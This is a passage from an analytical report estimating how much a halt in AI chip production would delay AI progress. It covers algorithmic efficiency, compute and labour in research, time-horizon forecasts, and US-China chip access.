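Estimates of inference progress vary for a similar reason. MIRI estimates that the price per token for a given benchmark score falls 37x to 82x a year, but newer models use more tokens per answer. A separate study cited by MIRI accounts for this and finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5x to 10x a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, that study attributes about 3x a year to algorithms.

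| Estimate | Kind of progress | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training to a known level | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier, all training methods | 6x (range 1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, all training methods | 16x to 60x |
| Study of prices cited by MIRI | Inference | About 3x |

Ho and colleagues provide the most useful estimate for the growth buffer. They calculate that if training computation had stayed fixed, better methods would have raised frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the actual rise of about 0.55 units a year. The uncertainty in k allows anything from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for the contribution from software alone.

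That would do a lot to sustain progress after a halt, but the calculation holds only the size of the training runs fixed. The researchers who found the better methods had more chips for experiments every year, which they would not have after a halt.

### How much of the progress came from larger training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had made language models more efficient. Ho's 2024 study had estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team took a small modern model, removed its improvements one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed.

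Most of the improvements each gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes the team tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous estimates from other research for changes the team could not test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared only in larger training runs. The *Transformer*, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind most current language models and replaced an older design called the LSTM. In Gundlach's experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs gives the Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

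Another change, Chinchilla scaling, corrected how developers divided computation between larger models and more data. It also became more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of the doublings in that gain.

So some of what looks like new invention is the effect of more computation. Suppose a developer trains a larger Transformer each year, using the same improved design. Even though the design doesn't change, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. If training runs stopped growing, this part of the measured progress would stop too.

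The evidence has large gaps. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the 352-fold figure is extrapolated very far beyond the tested sizes. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models became common. It cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models brought about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. But these models need much more inference, which would have to run on the same fixed stock of chips.

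Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms. That would help somewhat after a halt, because people can write new problems and check answers without new accelerators. It would help less if AI models had to generate the data, because that takes chips.

Nor does a dependence on scale mean that software would stop improving on the day of the halt. A simple model in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, helps to explain why. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training computation. In the usual view, capability is A × T, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme version of scale dependence, it is:

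capability = min(A, T) × T

If computation (T) is fixed at 10 and the quality of algorithms (A) rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 20, capability stays at 100, because there is too little computation to use the better algorithms. How soon a developer reached that ceiling would depend on how many unused improvements it could find for runs of the present size.

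A halt would also leave developers able to train at a very large scale. They could still test new methods in runs as large as any before the halt, and would lose only the methods that need larger ones. Researchers have also had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, since they expected to have more the next year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a long shortage could change what researchers look for, as it already has to some extent in universities. That is plausible, but universities have not kept up with the frontier this way.

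### What past discoveries cost

The best evidence that software progress needs few chips comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, it adds up the operations in all the experiments reported in the innovation's original paper and records the speed of the hardware.

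Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could repeat in under two days. The experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out one of the Transformer's main steps, took about 16 times as many. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a long training run, though some of these nine did need many chips at once.

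About half of the innovations would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to eight H100s, or if the limit had been the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Caps alone would therefore probably have only a limited effect, according to the paper.

A halt would leave developers with far more than eight H100s. If the paper's trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. The hypothetical developer with 1 million H100e, half of them for R&D, could run 500 experiments of that size at once. But the hardware used for a typical innovation has been growing 2.1-fold a year. If that continued for three more years while the developer's stock of chips stayed fixed, it could run only about 50 at once. The growth may partly reflect researchers having more chips available, in which case they could use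 fewer per experiment.

The conclusion's weakness is that the compute reported for a discovery includes only the published experiments. If a research team tries 100 ideas at 10^20 operations each and one works, the team reports 10^20 operations, but the discovery took 10^22. The paper acknowledges this, and also that its figures leave out earlier research and later tests at larger scale.

Developers' spending suggests that these hidden compute requirements are enormous. In 2024, 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending did not go to final training runs. If discoveries took only a few weeks on one H100, almost all of that money was wasted. Some of it paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, and researchers with plenty of chips are no doubt careless with them, but a company that competes for scarce chips is unlikely to waste that much.

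Recognising a good idea also takes computation. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, a small experiment could not have revealed most of its value. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used little computation, which is consistent with this finding if most of the computation went into later tests.

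Counting innovations also treats them all as equally important. A cap that blocks half of the list could eliminate almost none of the gains or almost all of them, depending on which half. The catalogue is good evidence that many useful ideas would still appear after a halt, but much weaker evidence that they would appear at the old rate.

### Could AI researchers replace new chips?

So far, human researchers have done most of this work. If AI systems could do it, a developer could expand its research staff without hiring anyone or buying a chip. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this might lead to rapid progress on existing hardware:

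1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI researchers.
2. A developer runs many copies of them on chips it already has.
3. They find better methods, and the developer uses these to train a better model on the same chips.
4. The better model does better research, and the cycle repeats.

If each cycle of software improvement makes the next one faster, Forethought calls the result a *software intelligence explosion*. It argues that hardware constraints would not then prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A halt in chip production would do little to slow the process once it had begun.

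The main objection is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to run experiments. A researcher with a hundred promising ideas may have enough chips to test only ten. Better judgement would help choose the right ten, and better code would reduce the compute each test needs. People disagree about how far such skill can make up for a shortage of experiments.

To economists, this is a question of whether labour and compute are *substitutes* or *complements*. Suppose a third of research spending goes to salaries and the rest to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that found roughly this split in the cost of training models. The table gives the increase in total research output if the number of equally good researchers rises and the chips for experiments stay the same.

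| How labour and experiments combine | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute | No increase | No increase |
| Each partly replaces the other (labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)) | 2.2x | 10x |
| Each fully replaces the other | 4x | 334x |

Estimates of how much more researchers would speed up software progress on a fixed stock of chips are fairly close together for a tenfold increase in researchers, but range from no effect to explosive growth for a thousandfold increase. Historical data can't easily settle the question, because no company has ever had a thousand times more researchers than its chips could support.

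In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the relationship between labour and compute from changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, a team that includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they do, each useful experiment has needed more compute as frontier models have grown, and a halt would at least stop that increase.

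In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, an assumption they acknowledge rules out a software-only explosion. The laboratories could provide more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

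### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in human staff or compute. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It is a suitable test for a halt, because a halt fixes the supply of chips. In simplified form, their condition is:

return to research × research gain per capability point × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

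The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors assume that both have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute increases by a factor of e (about 2.7). With a ratio of 1, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

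One estimate of the actual gain uses a survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Even 9% per point is probably too high. It relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which the authors think are very likely too high. It also covers only human labour, and research needs experiments as well. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

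The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it relies on an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency has instead been growing tenfold each year, as a more recent Epoch AI estimate suggests, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%. The self-reported 9% would then be enough for acceleration, but the adjusted 3% would not. It is reasonable to conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin may be smaller than the 15% threshold suggests.

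If software improvement fell short of the threshold, progress would continue but slow over time. The following table applies the paper's main figures to a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. It assumes that doubling research effort doubles the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Research gain per capability point | Efficiency after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
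| 0% (AI does not help) | 2.1x | 4.3x | 6.5x |
| 9% (based on self-reports) | 2.5x | 7.7x | 16x |
| 15% (the threshold) | 3x | 27x | 243x |

The rows barely differ in the first year but diverge widely by the fifth. Even if AI does not help, efficiency in the first year still improves at more than two-thirds of the old threefold rate. A short halt would therefore do little damage to software progress under any of these assumptions, while the effect of a long one would depend mostly on how good AI becomes at research. The table underestimates progress if developers keep hiring, and overestimates it if AI tools help mainly with tasks where easy improvements soon run out.

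### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures suggest that AI's contribution to research is growing, although outsiders cannot check most of them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several from 2026:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's test of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
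- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures the rate of discovery. AI can write a lot of code without producing better ideas, and OpenAI's figure measures only how much it uses its models. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These gains are smaller than Anthropic's and are also self-reported.

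Tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results. According to the laboratories' reports on their latest models, AI generally does better than people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fails at complicated debugging. METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result for agents comes from a single run, so it is only a rough indication.

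Automating the easier parts of research may generally bring only limited gains. If the code that runs a calculation on a chip already achieves 50% of the maximum speed, AI can at most double it. If AI improves one half of a process while the other half stays the same, the whole process can become at most twice as fast. Such limits would produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless AI also learned to improve the parts that people still do. Cunningham and colleagues consider such bursts likely, but they think the feedback has been getting stronger with each generation of models.

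### AI researchers need chips too

AI systems that do research would run on the same fixed stock of chips as their experiments. At present they seem to use little of it. The share of OpenAI's research compute used this way grew 100-fold in six months, so it cannot have started above 1%. If AI researchers use 5% of a developer's R&D compute, doubling their number reduces what is left for everything else by only about 5%. If they already use 40%, doubling their number cuts the rest by two-thirds, from 60% of the total to 20%.

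More efficient inference would ease this conflict. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, the same chips could run nine times as many AI researchers after two years. But developers would probably want to use the best models for research, and those tend to think for longer and need more compute. Developers would also have to choose between using a chip to run another AI researcher and using it to test the ideas of those they already had. The more research depends on experiments, the sooner chips would become more useful for experiments than for running additional researchers.

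## How much a halt would delay AI capabilities

How long a halt in chip production would delay AI progress depends on how AI capability responds to compute. Whitfill and colleagues developed the most useful model of this relationship in November 2025. They built it to forecast a gradual slowdown in compute growth, but its equations can be extended to a complete stop.

### From compute to longer tasks

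One measure of AI capability is *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

An AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, so an employer may not be able to hand it a day's work. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The people who set the reference times were also slower than top engineers at AI companies would be. The horizon is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than to what AI can do in an office.

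The model has two equations. The first makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the computation in a training run, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, and E is the compute used for experiments. λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research fleet adds the same amount to A every year. Raising A from 1 to 2 doubles efficiency, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases efficiency by only a third. With a smaller β, these percentage gains shrink more slowly.

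If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that F is a power law: the horizon rises with effective compute raised to a fixed exponent. If training and experiments also keep their shares of R&D compute, the result is:

growth of horizon = exponent × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

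Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so if compute grew at half its old exponential rate, the horizon would eventually double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

### The test and the slowdown forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so differences in horizon within a family should come from training compute. The Llama horizons were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The researchers estimated other horizons from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

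On a logarithmic scale, a single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining about 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The largest models fell slightly below the line, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which was too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

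This is decent evidence for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but not for the second, which matters more to the effect of a halt. No comparable experiment shows that algorithms improve in proportion to some power of experimental compute. Ho and colleagues also warn that better algorithms may add more capability at some training budgets than at others. They left measuring this effect to future work, but it matters here because a halt fixes the budget.

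Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply growth close to the old rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. They estimate that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend and in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the slow period.

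These delays could be underestimates. The levelling-off among the largest models is weak evidence that extra compute brings diminishing returns. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

All of this concerns a slowdown, in which new and better chips still arrive every year. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if growth in frontier compute slows around 2029, because constant spending would keep adding to the stock of chips, chips would keep improving, and companies can do research with the compute they have. A halt would remove the first two reasons.

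### Extending the equations to a halt

The proportional formula describes long-run progress, after algorithms have adjusted to the growth of compute. With zero compute growth, it gives zero progress from the first day, which can't be right because researchers with a fixed fleet can still find improvements. Whitfill and colleagues could ignore the adjustment because it takes only months when compute is growing fast. In a halt, the adjustment would last for years and account for all the progress made.

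The calculation that follows is an illustration built on their equations, not a forecast that they made. It goes back to the second equation and holds E fixed. If g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency before the halt, the solution is:

A(t) ÷ A₀ = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is efficiency when compute stops growing, and t is the number of years since then. The paper estimates that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25 (the natural logarithm of 3.5). With β at 1, efficiency rises to 2.25 times its starting level after one year and 3.5 times after two. On the old trend, it would have risen 3.5-fold in one year and 12-fold in two.

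The exponent converts these gains into a longer horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold, effective compute grows 14- to 18-fold, and an exponent between 0.42 and 0.45 converts that growth into a 3.3-fold gain. The paper's direct estimate from Llama and Qwen is 0.454. The agreement is partly circular, because the 3.5 was calculated from that estimate.

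With the exponent at 0.454, two years of software progress on fixed compute would make the horizon about 1.8 times as long (3.5^0.454), compared with 11 times as long on the old trend.

The estimate of 3.5-fold yearly progress in algorithms is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, but this hardly affects the result. If algorithms were improving faster, each gain in effective compute must have lengthened the horizon less, because the horizon's observed growth is the same. With tenfold yearly progress, for example, the exponent has to be about 0.33, and the horizon again rises about 1.8-fold in two years. At either end of the interval, it rises about 1.65-fold.

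The value of β matters more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages earlier estimates from three areas of AI research and gets 1.01. Those estimates treat researchers, not compute, as the input, so they support a β of 1 only indirectly. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) uses values from 0.3 to 1, which he describes as educated guesses.

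### Six months, two years and five years

The table applies the formula to halts of six months, two years and five years, counted from when new chips stop reaching data centres. That could be anything from a few months to a year after the factories stop. Six months is longer than the delay expected from most earthquakes. After the loss of Taiwan, it would take roughly two years to get a small new supply of chips and five years to return to the old volume.

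The first number in each entry is the horizon at the end of the period, relative to its starting level. The second is how far the horizon has fallen behind the old trend.

| Case | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, horizon doubles every 7 months | 1.8x | 11x | 380x |
| Halt, β = 1 | 1.2x, 4 months behind | 1.8x, 18 months behind | 2.5x, 51 months behind |
| Halt, β = 0.3 | 1.3x, 3 months behind | 2.3x, 15 months behind | 5x, 44 months behind |
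| Halt, β = 2 | 1.2x, 4 months behind | 1.5x, 20 months behind | 1.8x, 54 months behind |
| Halt, β = 1, with 2.2x compute moved in on day one | 2.1x, slightly ahead | 3.3x, 12 months behind | 4.8x, 44 months behind |
| No halt, horizon doubles every 4 months | 2.8x | 64x | 33,000x |
| Halt, β = 1, after 4-month doubling | 1.5x, 4 months behind | 2.7x, 18 months behind | 4.9x, 51 months behind |

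The effect of a six-month halt on AI capabilities would be hard to notice. Developers release major models months apart, so four months of lost progress could look like one late release. Any model released in the first months of the halt would also have begun training before it started.

Reallocating chips could hide even that delay. The five largest developers could increase their computing power 2.2-fold by taking all the AI chips they don't already have, which would allow larger training runs and speed up research. But in the table, all the chips move on the first day, when most would still be under contract to others. Arranging the transfer would take much of a six-month halt.

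Over two years, reallocation recovers only about a third of the progress lost to the halt. Developers make about 12 months of normal progress with reallocation and about six without it. A five-year halt causes more than two and a half times the delay of a two-year halt, because most of the progress during a halt comes early. With β at 1, the last three years add only about three months of normal progress.

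The five-year row also leaves out chip failures. If 6% of the stock failed each year and developers spread the loss evenly, the horizon after five years would be 2.0 times its starting length instead of 2.5.

Recent progress has been faster than the seven-month trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three since 2024. The last two rows of the table assume that each gain in effective compute now lengthens the horizon more, with algorithms and training compute growing as before. A halt then delays progress by the same number of months, but each month of delay means much more lost progress. Two years into a halt, the horizon is 2.7 times its starting length, compared with 64 times without a halt.

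If the speed-up came from faster algorithms instead, developers would be about 19 months behind after two years, almost the same delay. A third possibility is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, in which case a model driven only by compute is the wrong one to use.

The choice of β matters much more if the halt goes on indefinitely. With β at 1, the horizon takes almost three years to double once and another 13 to double again. With β at 0.3, the first doubling takes about a year and a half and the second another two and a half. An equation fitted to seven years of rapid growth is not a reliable guide to 16 years of stagnation, but the gap between these results shows how much less certain forecasts are for a very long halt than for a two-year one.

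### A pause, a lasting delay or a slower path

The months in the table describe the position on the day new chips start arriving again. What happens after that could take three forms:

- In a *temporary pause*, capabilities return to the old trend line, and later milestones arrive on their original dates.
- In a *lasting delay*, growth resumes at the old rate from a lower level, and every later milestone arrives late by about the same amount.
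- On a *permanently slower path*, growth resumes at a lower rate, and each milestone is later than the one before.

A true pause is the hardest to achieve, because the industry has to make up all the missing chips. Suppose the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, production stopped for two years, and the industry wanted to be back on trend two years after the restart. In the two years after the restart, it would have to add 38 times the stock it had at the halt, as much as it would have added in four years without the halt. On average, each of those two years would need about 30 times the computing power sold in the last year before the halt.

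Builders could shorten the delay by adding power and data centres during the halt, so that new chips would not have to wait for them. Chip designers could also keep working. If they maintained the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chip performance, chips made after two years would be about 2.6 times as fast as the last ones made before the halt. But on the old trend, the computing power added each year would have grown 6.25-fold by then, so factories would still need to make about 2.4 times as many chips a year as before the halt to match that, and more to replace the lost output. Designers also need working factories to test new chips, which they might not have after a war.

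If compute growth resumes at its old rate, the delay is lasting, and in the equations it grows longer than the figures in the table. After a two-year halt with β at 1, developers are 18 months behind when chips return. They are about 21 months behind one year after that and about 23 months behind after two. The delay eventually reaches the full 24 months.

Software progress during a halt brings some gains forward but does not permanently shorten the delay, at least while compute is the only input to research. Researchers would have found most of the improvements made during the halt anyway, and sooner, with more chips. When compute starts growing again, they have already used up many of the ideas they can find with a fleet of that size, so algorithms improve more slowly than usual until the fleet catches up.

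A slower path is most likely after a war that destroys factories and scatters their engineers. If the stock grew about 1.6-fold a year after the restart, which is half the old exponential rate, the horizon would double every 14 months. Each year would then add about six months to the delay. Five years after a two-year halt ended, developers would be roughly four and a half years behind.

Comparing a halt with the old trend also overstates how much AI would progress without one. OpenAI's projections imply that compute growth will slow around 2028 anyway. If it does, a two-year halt starting then would still delay later milestones by about two years, but AI would have progressed less in those years even without the halt, so fewer capabilities would be missing at the end.

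Published AI forecasts rarely allow for such a halt. METR puts the median date for 99% automation of AI research at 2032, but assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does not mention a conflict over Taiwan in its overall forecasts. When the post appeared, a prediction market put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%. Even if the true chance is half that, a forecaster should assign a sizeable probability to AI progress being delayed by several years, rather than just add a few months to the median.

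### If AI can do the research

The main objection to these estimates is that, in the model, having more or better researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference to progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore cannot produce a software-only explosion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues many past discoveries that needed little hardware, which also counts against treating compute as the only input.

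Accounting for human researchers changes the answer only a little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The same equation implies that stopping compute growth altogether would eventually lower horizon growth by about 90%, so the horizon would take nearly six years to double.

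AI systems that do research could matter far more than human researchers because their number can grow much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number needed for up to a day of a person's work. In tests of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for that much work.

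This assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers, cost no more to run than current systems and use all of OpenAI's inference capacity. It still makes a thousandfold increase in research labour worth considering.

The halt formula can include a workforce of AI researchers. Better algorithms let the same chips run more of these researchers, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If labour has a third of the weight in research and compute has the rest, this effect lowers β from 1 to about 0.7. The table shows how many months of normal progress developers would make during each halt.

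| Input to research | Six-month halt | Two-year halt | Five-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 times the researchers from day one, labour has a third of the weight | 4 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 times the researchers from day one, labour has a third of the weight | 11 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| AI labour only | 3 months | More than 24 months | No limit in the model |

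With a thousand times the researchers, developers would make more progress in the first six months than without a halt. Progress would then slow, because experiments would still have to share the same chips. A two-year halt would leave developers about five months behind, and a five-year halt almost three years behind. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that running the new researchers takes no chips away from experiments.

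The last row uses the averages from Chan and colleagues, who consider the period after AI has taken over all research and leave out any limit from compute or data. Because their λ (1.40) is larger than their β (1.01), each doubling of software quality takes only about 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. The halt formula starts from a slower rate of software improvement. In it, the horizon trails the old trend for about 20 months because training compute is frozen, then overtakes the trend and soon grows without limit, which no real process can do.

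The paper doesn't present this as a prediction. Two of the three estimates behind the averages have credible intervals that extend into the range where progress fades. The paper also warns that the data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from having more chips. If so, progress on a fixed stock would be slower than these figures imply.

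The length of the delay depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used the *elasticity of substitution*, which is above 1 if labour and experiments can largely replace each other and below 1 if a shortage of either holds back research.

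The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when based on raw compute, which suggests that researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. It was −0.10 when based on the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If so, even a million AI researchers would do little to reduce the delay caused by a halt.

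Neither estimate is reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct data on research compute. The paper instead assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company, a ratio taken from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption particularly weakens the second estimate, because a constant ratio means the number of large experiments never changed.

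The model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out AI labour, while models that include it often lack a full account of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human researchers and leaves a full account of the roles of compute to future work, although it notes that experiments could be a bottleneck. Parker Whitfill does not treat the compute-only model as settled. In July 2026, he and Tom Cunningham wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities", because the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming.

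METR's model includes both labour and compute, and its results suggest that compute would be a serious constraint. It gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight. With values from the middle of the model's ranges, raising the share of research tasks that are automated from just under 40% to 99% makes research only about 2.4 times as fast on a fixed stock of chips. The result is deliberately cautious, because Kwa assumes that people will always be needed for some tasks and that AI's research judgement will never surpass theirs.

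The date of a halt also matters in Kwa's model, because the share of research that AI can automate depends on effective compute, which would grow more slowly after a halt. He assumes that effective compute must grow 4.5-fold to 67-fold for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%. At the pre-halt rate, that growth takes seven to 19 months. In a halt with β at 1, it takes almost three years at the low end and about half a century at the high end.

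A halt before AI could do most research would therefore also delay the automated researchers that might have made up for it, while a later halt might do little to slow them. AI could go from doing little research to doing most of it in a short time. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which the share of its R&D work that AI does on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

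## The United States and China when new chips stop arriving

A halt would affect the two leading AI countries differently. The United States has most of the world's accelerators but gets nearly all of its new ones from Taiwan. China has far fewer but makes some of its own. China has also faced a partial shortage since October 2022, when the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips. That shortage is the closest existing precedent for a halt.

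### What China could still get

The United States has changed the rules several times, and each version left China with some ways to get hardware.

| Period | What China could buy legally | What it stockpiled, smuggled or made |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia chips with slower connections, such as the H800 | Smuggling on a small scale |
| October 2023 to the end of 2024 | The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet the tighter rules | About 159,000 smuggled H100e in 2024; about 13 million stacks of foreign memory; $500 million of TSMC wafers |
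| 2025 | The H20 until April and again from July, when China restricted it instead | About 480,000 smuggled H100e; 800,000 Huawei chips, many with foreign parts |
| 2026 | More on paper, but little in practice | About 1.5 million Huawei chips |

The smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the total in two ways. The first takes the almost 300,000 H100e of chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing by the end of 2025, and adds an allowance for undetected cases. In the largest reported case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells.

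The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and the combined estimate is 660,000. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Customs records provide some independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

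Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's total computing power. Including them, China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, a tenth of what chip companies had sold worldwide. This total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

Legal sales might have added much more in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. According to IFP, Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved production capacity to its newer Rubin chips. China's government was also an obstacle. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes regulators privately telling companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

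### How well Chinese models kept up

The best-known example of progress under the controls is DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024. According to its technical report, the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. That is less than two months on about a thousandth of the computing power China had a year later. This excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

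At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found Chinese models catching up on benchmarks, even though the United States had far more chips, and better ones.

China has stayed within about a year of the United States in AI with perhaps a seventh of its computing power. This suggests AI could keep improving through a halt, but the comparison has two big problems.

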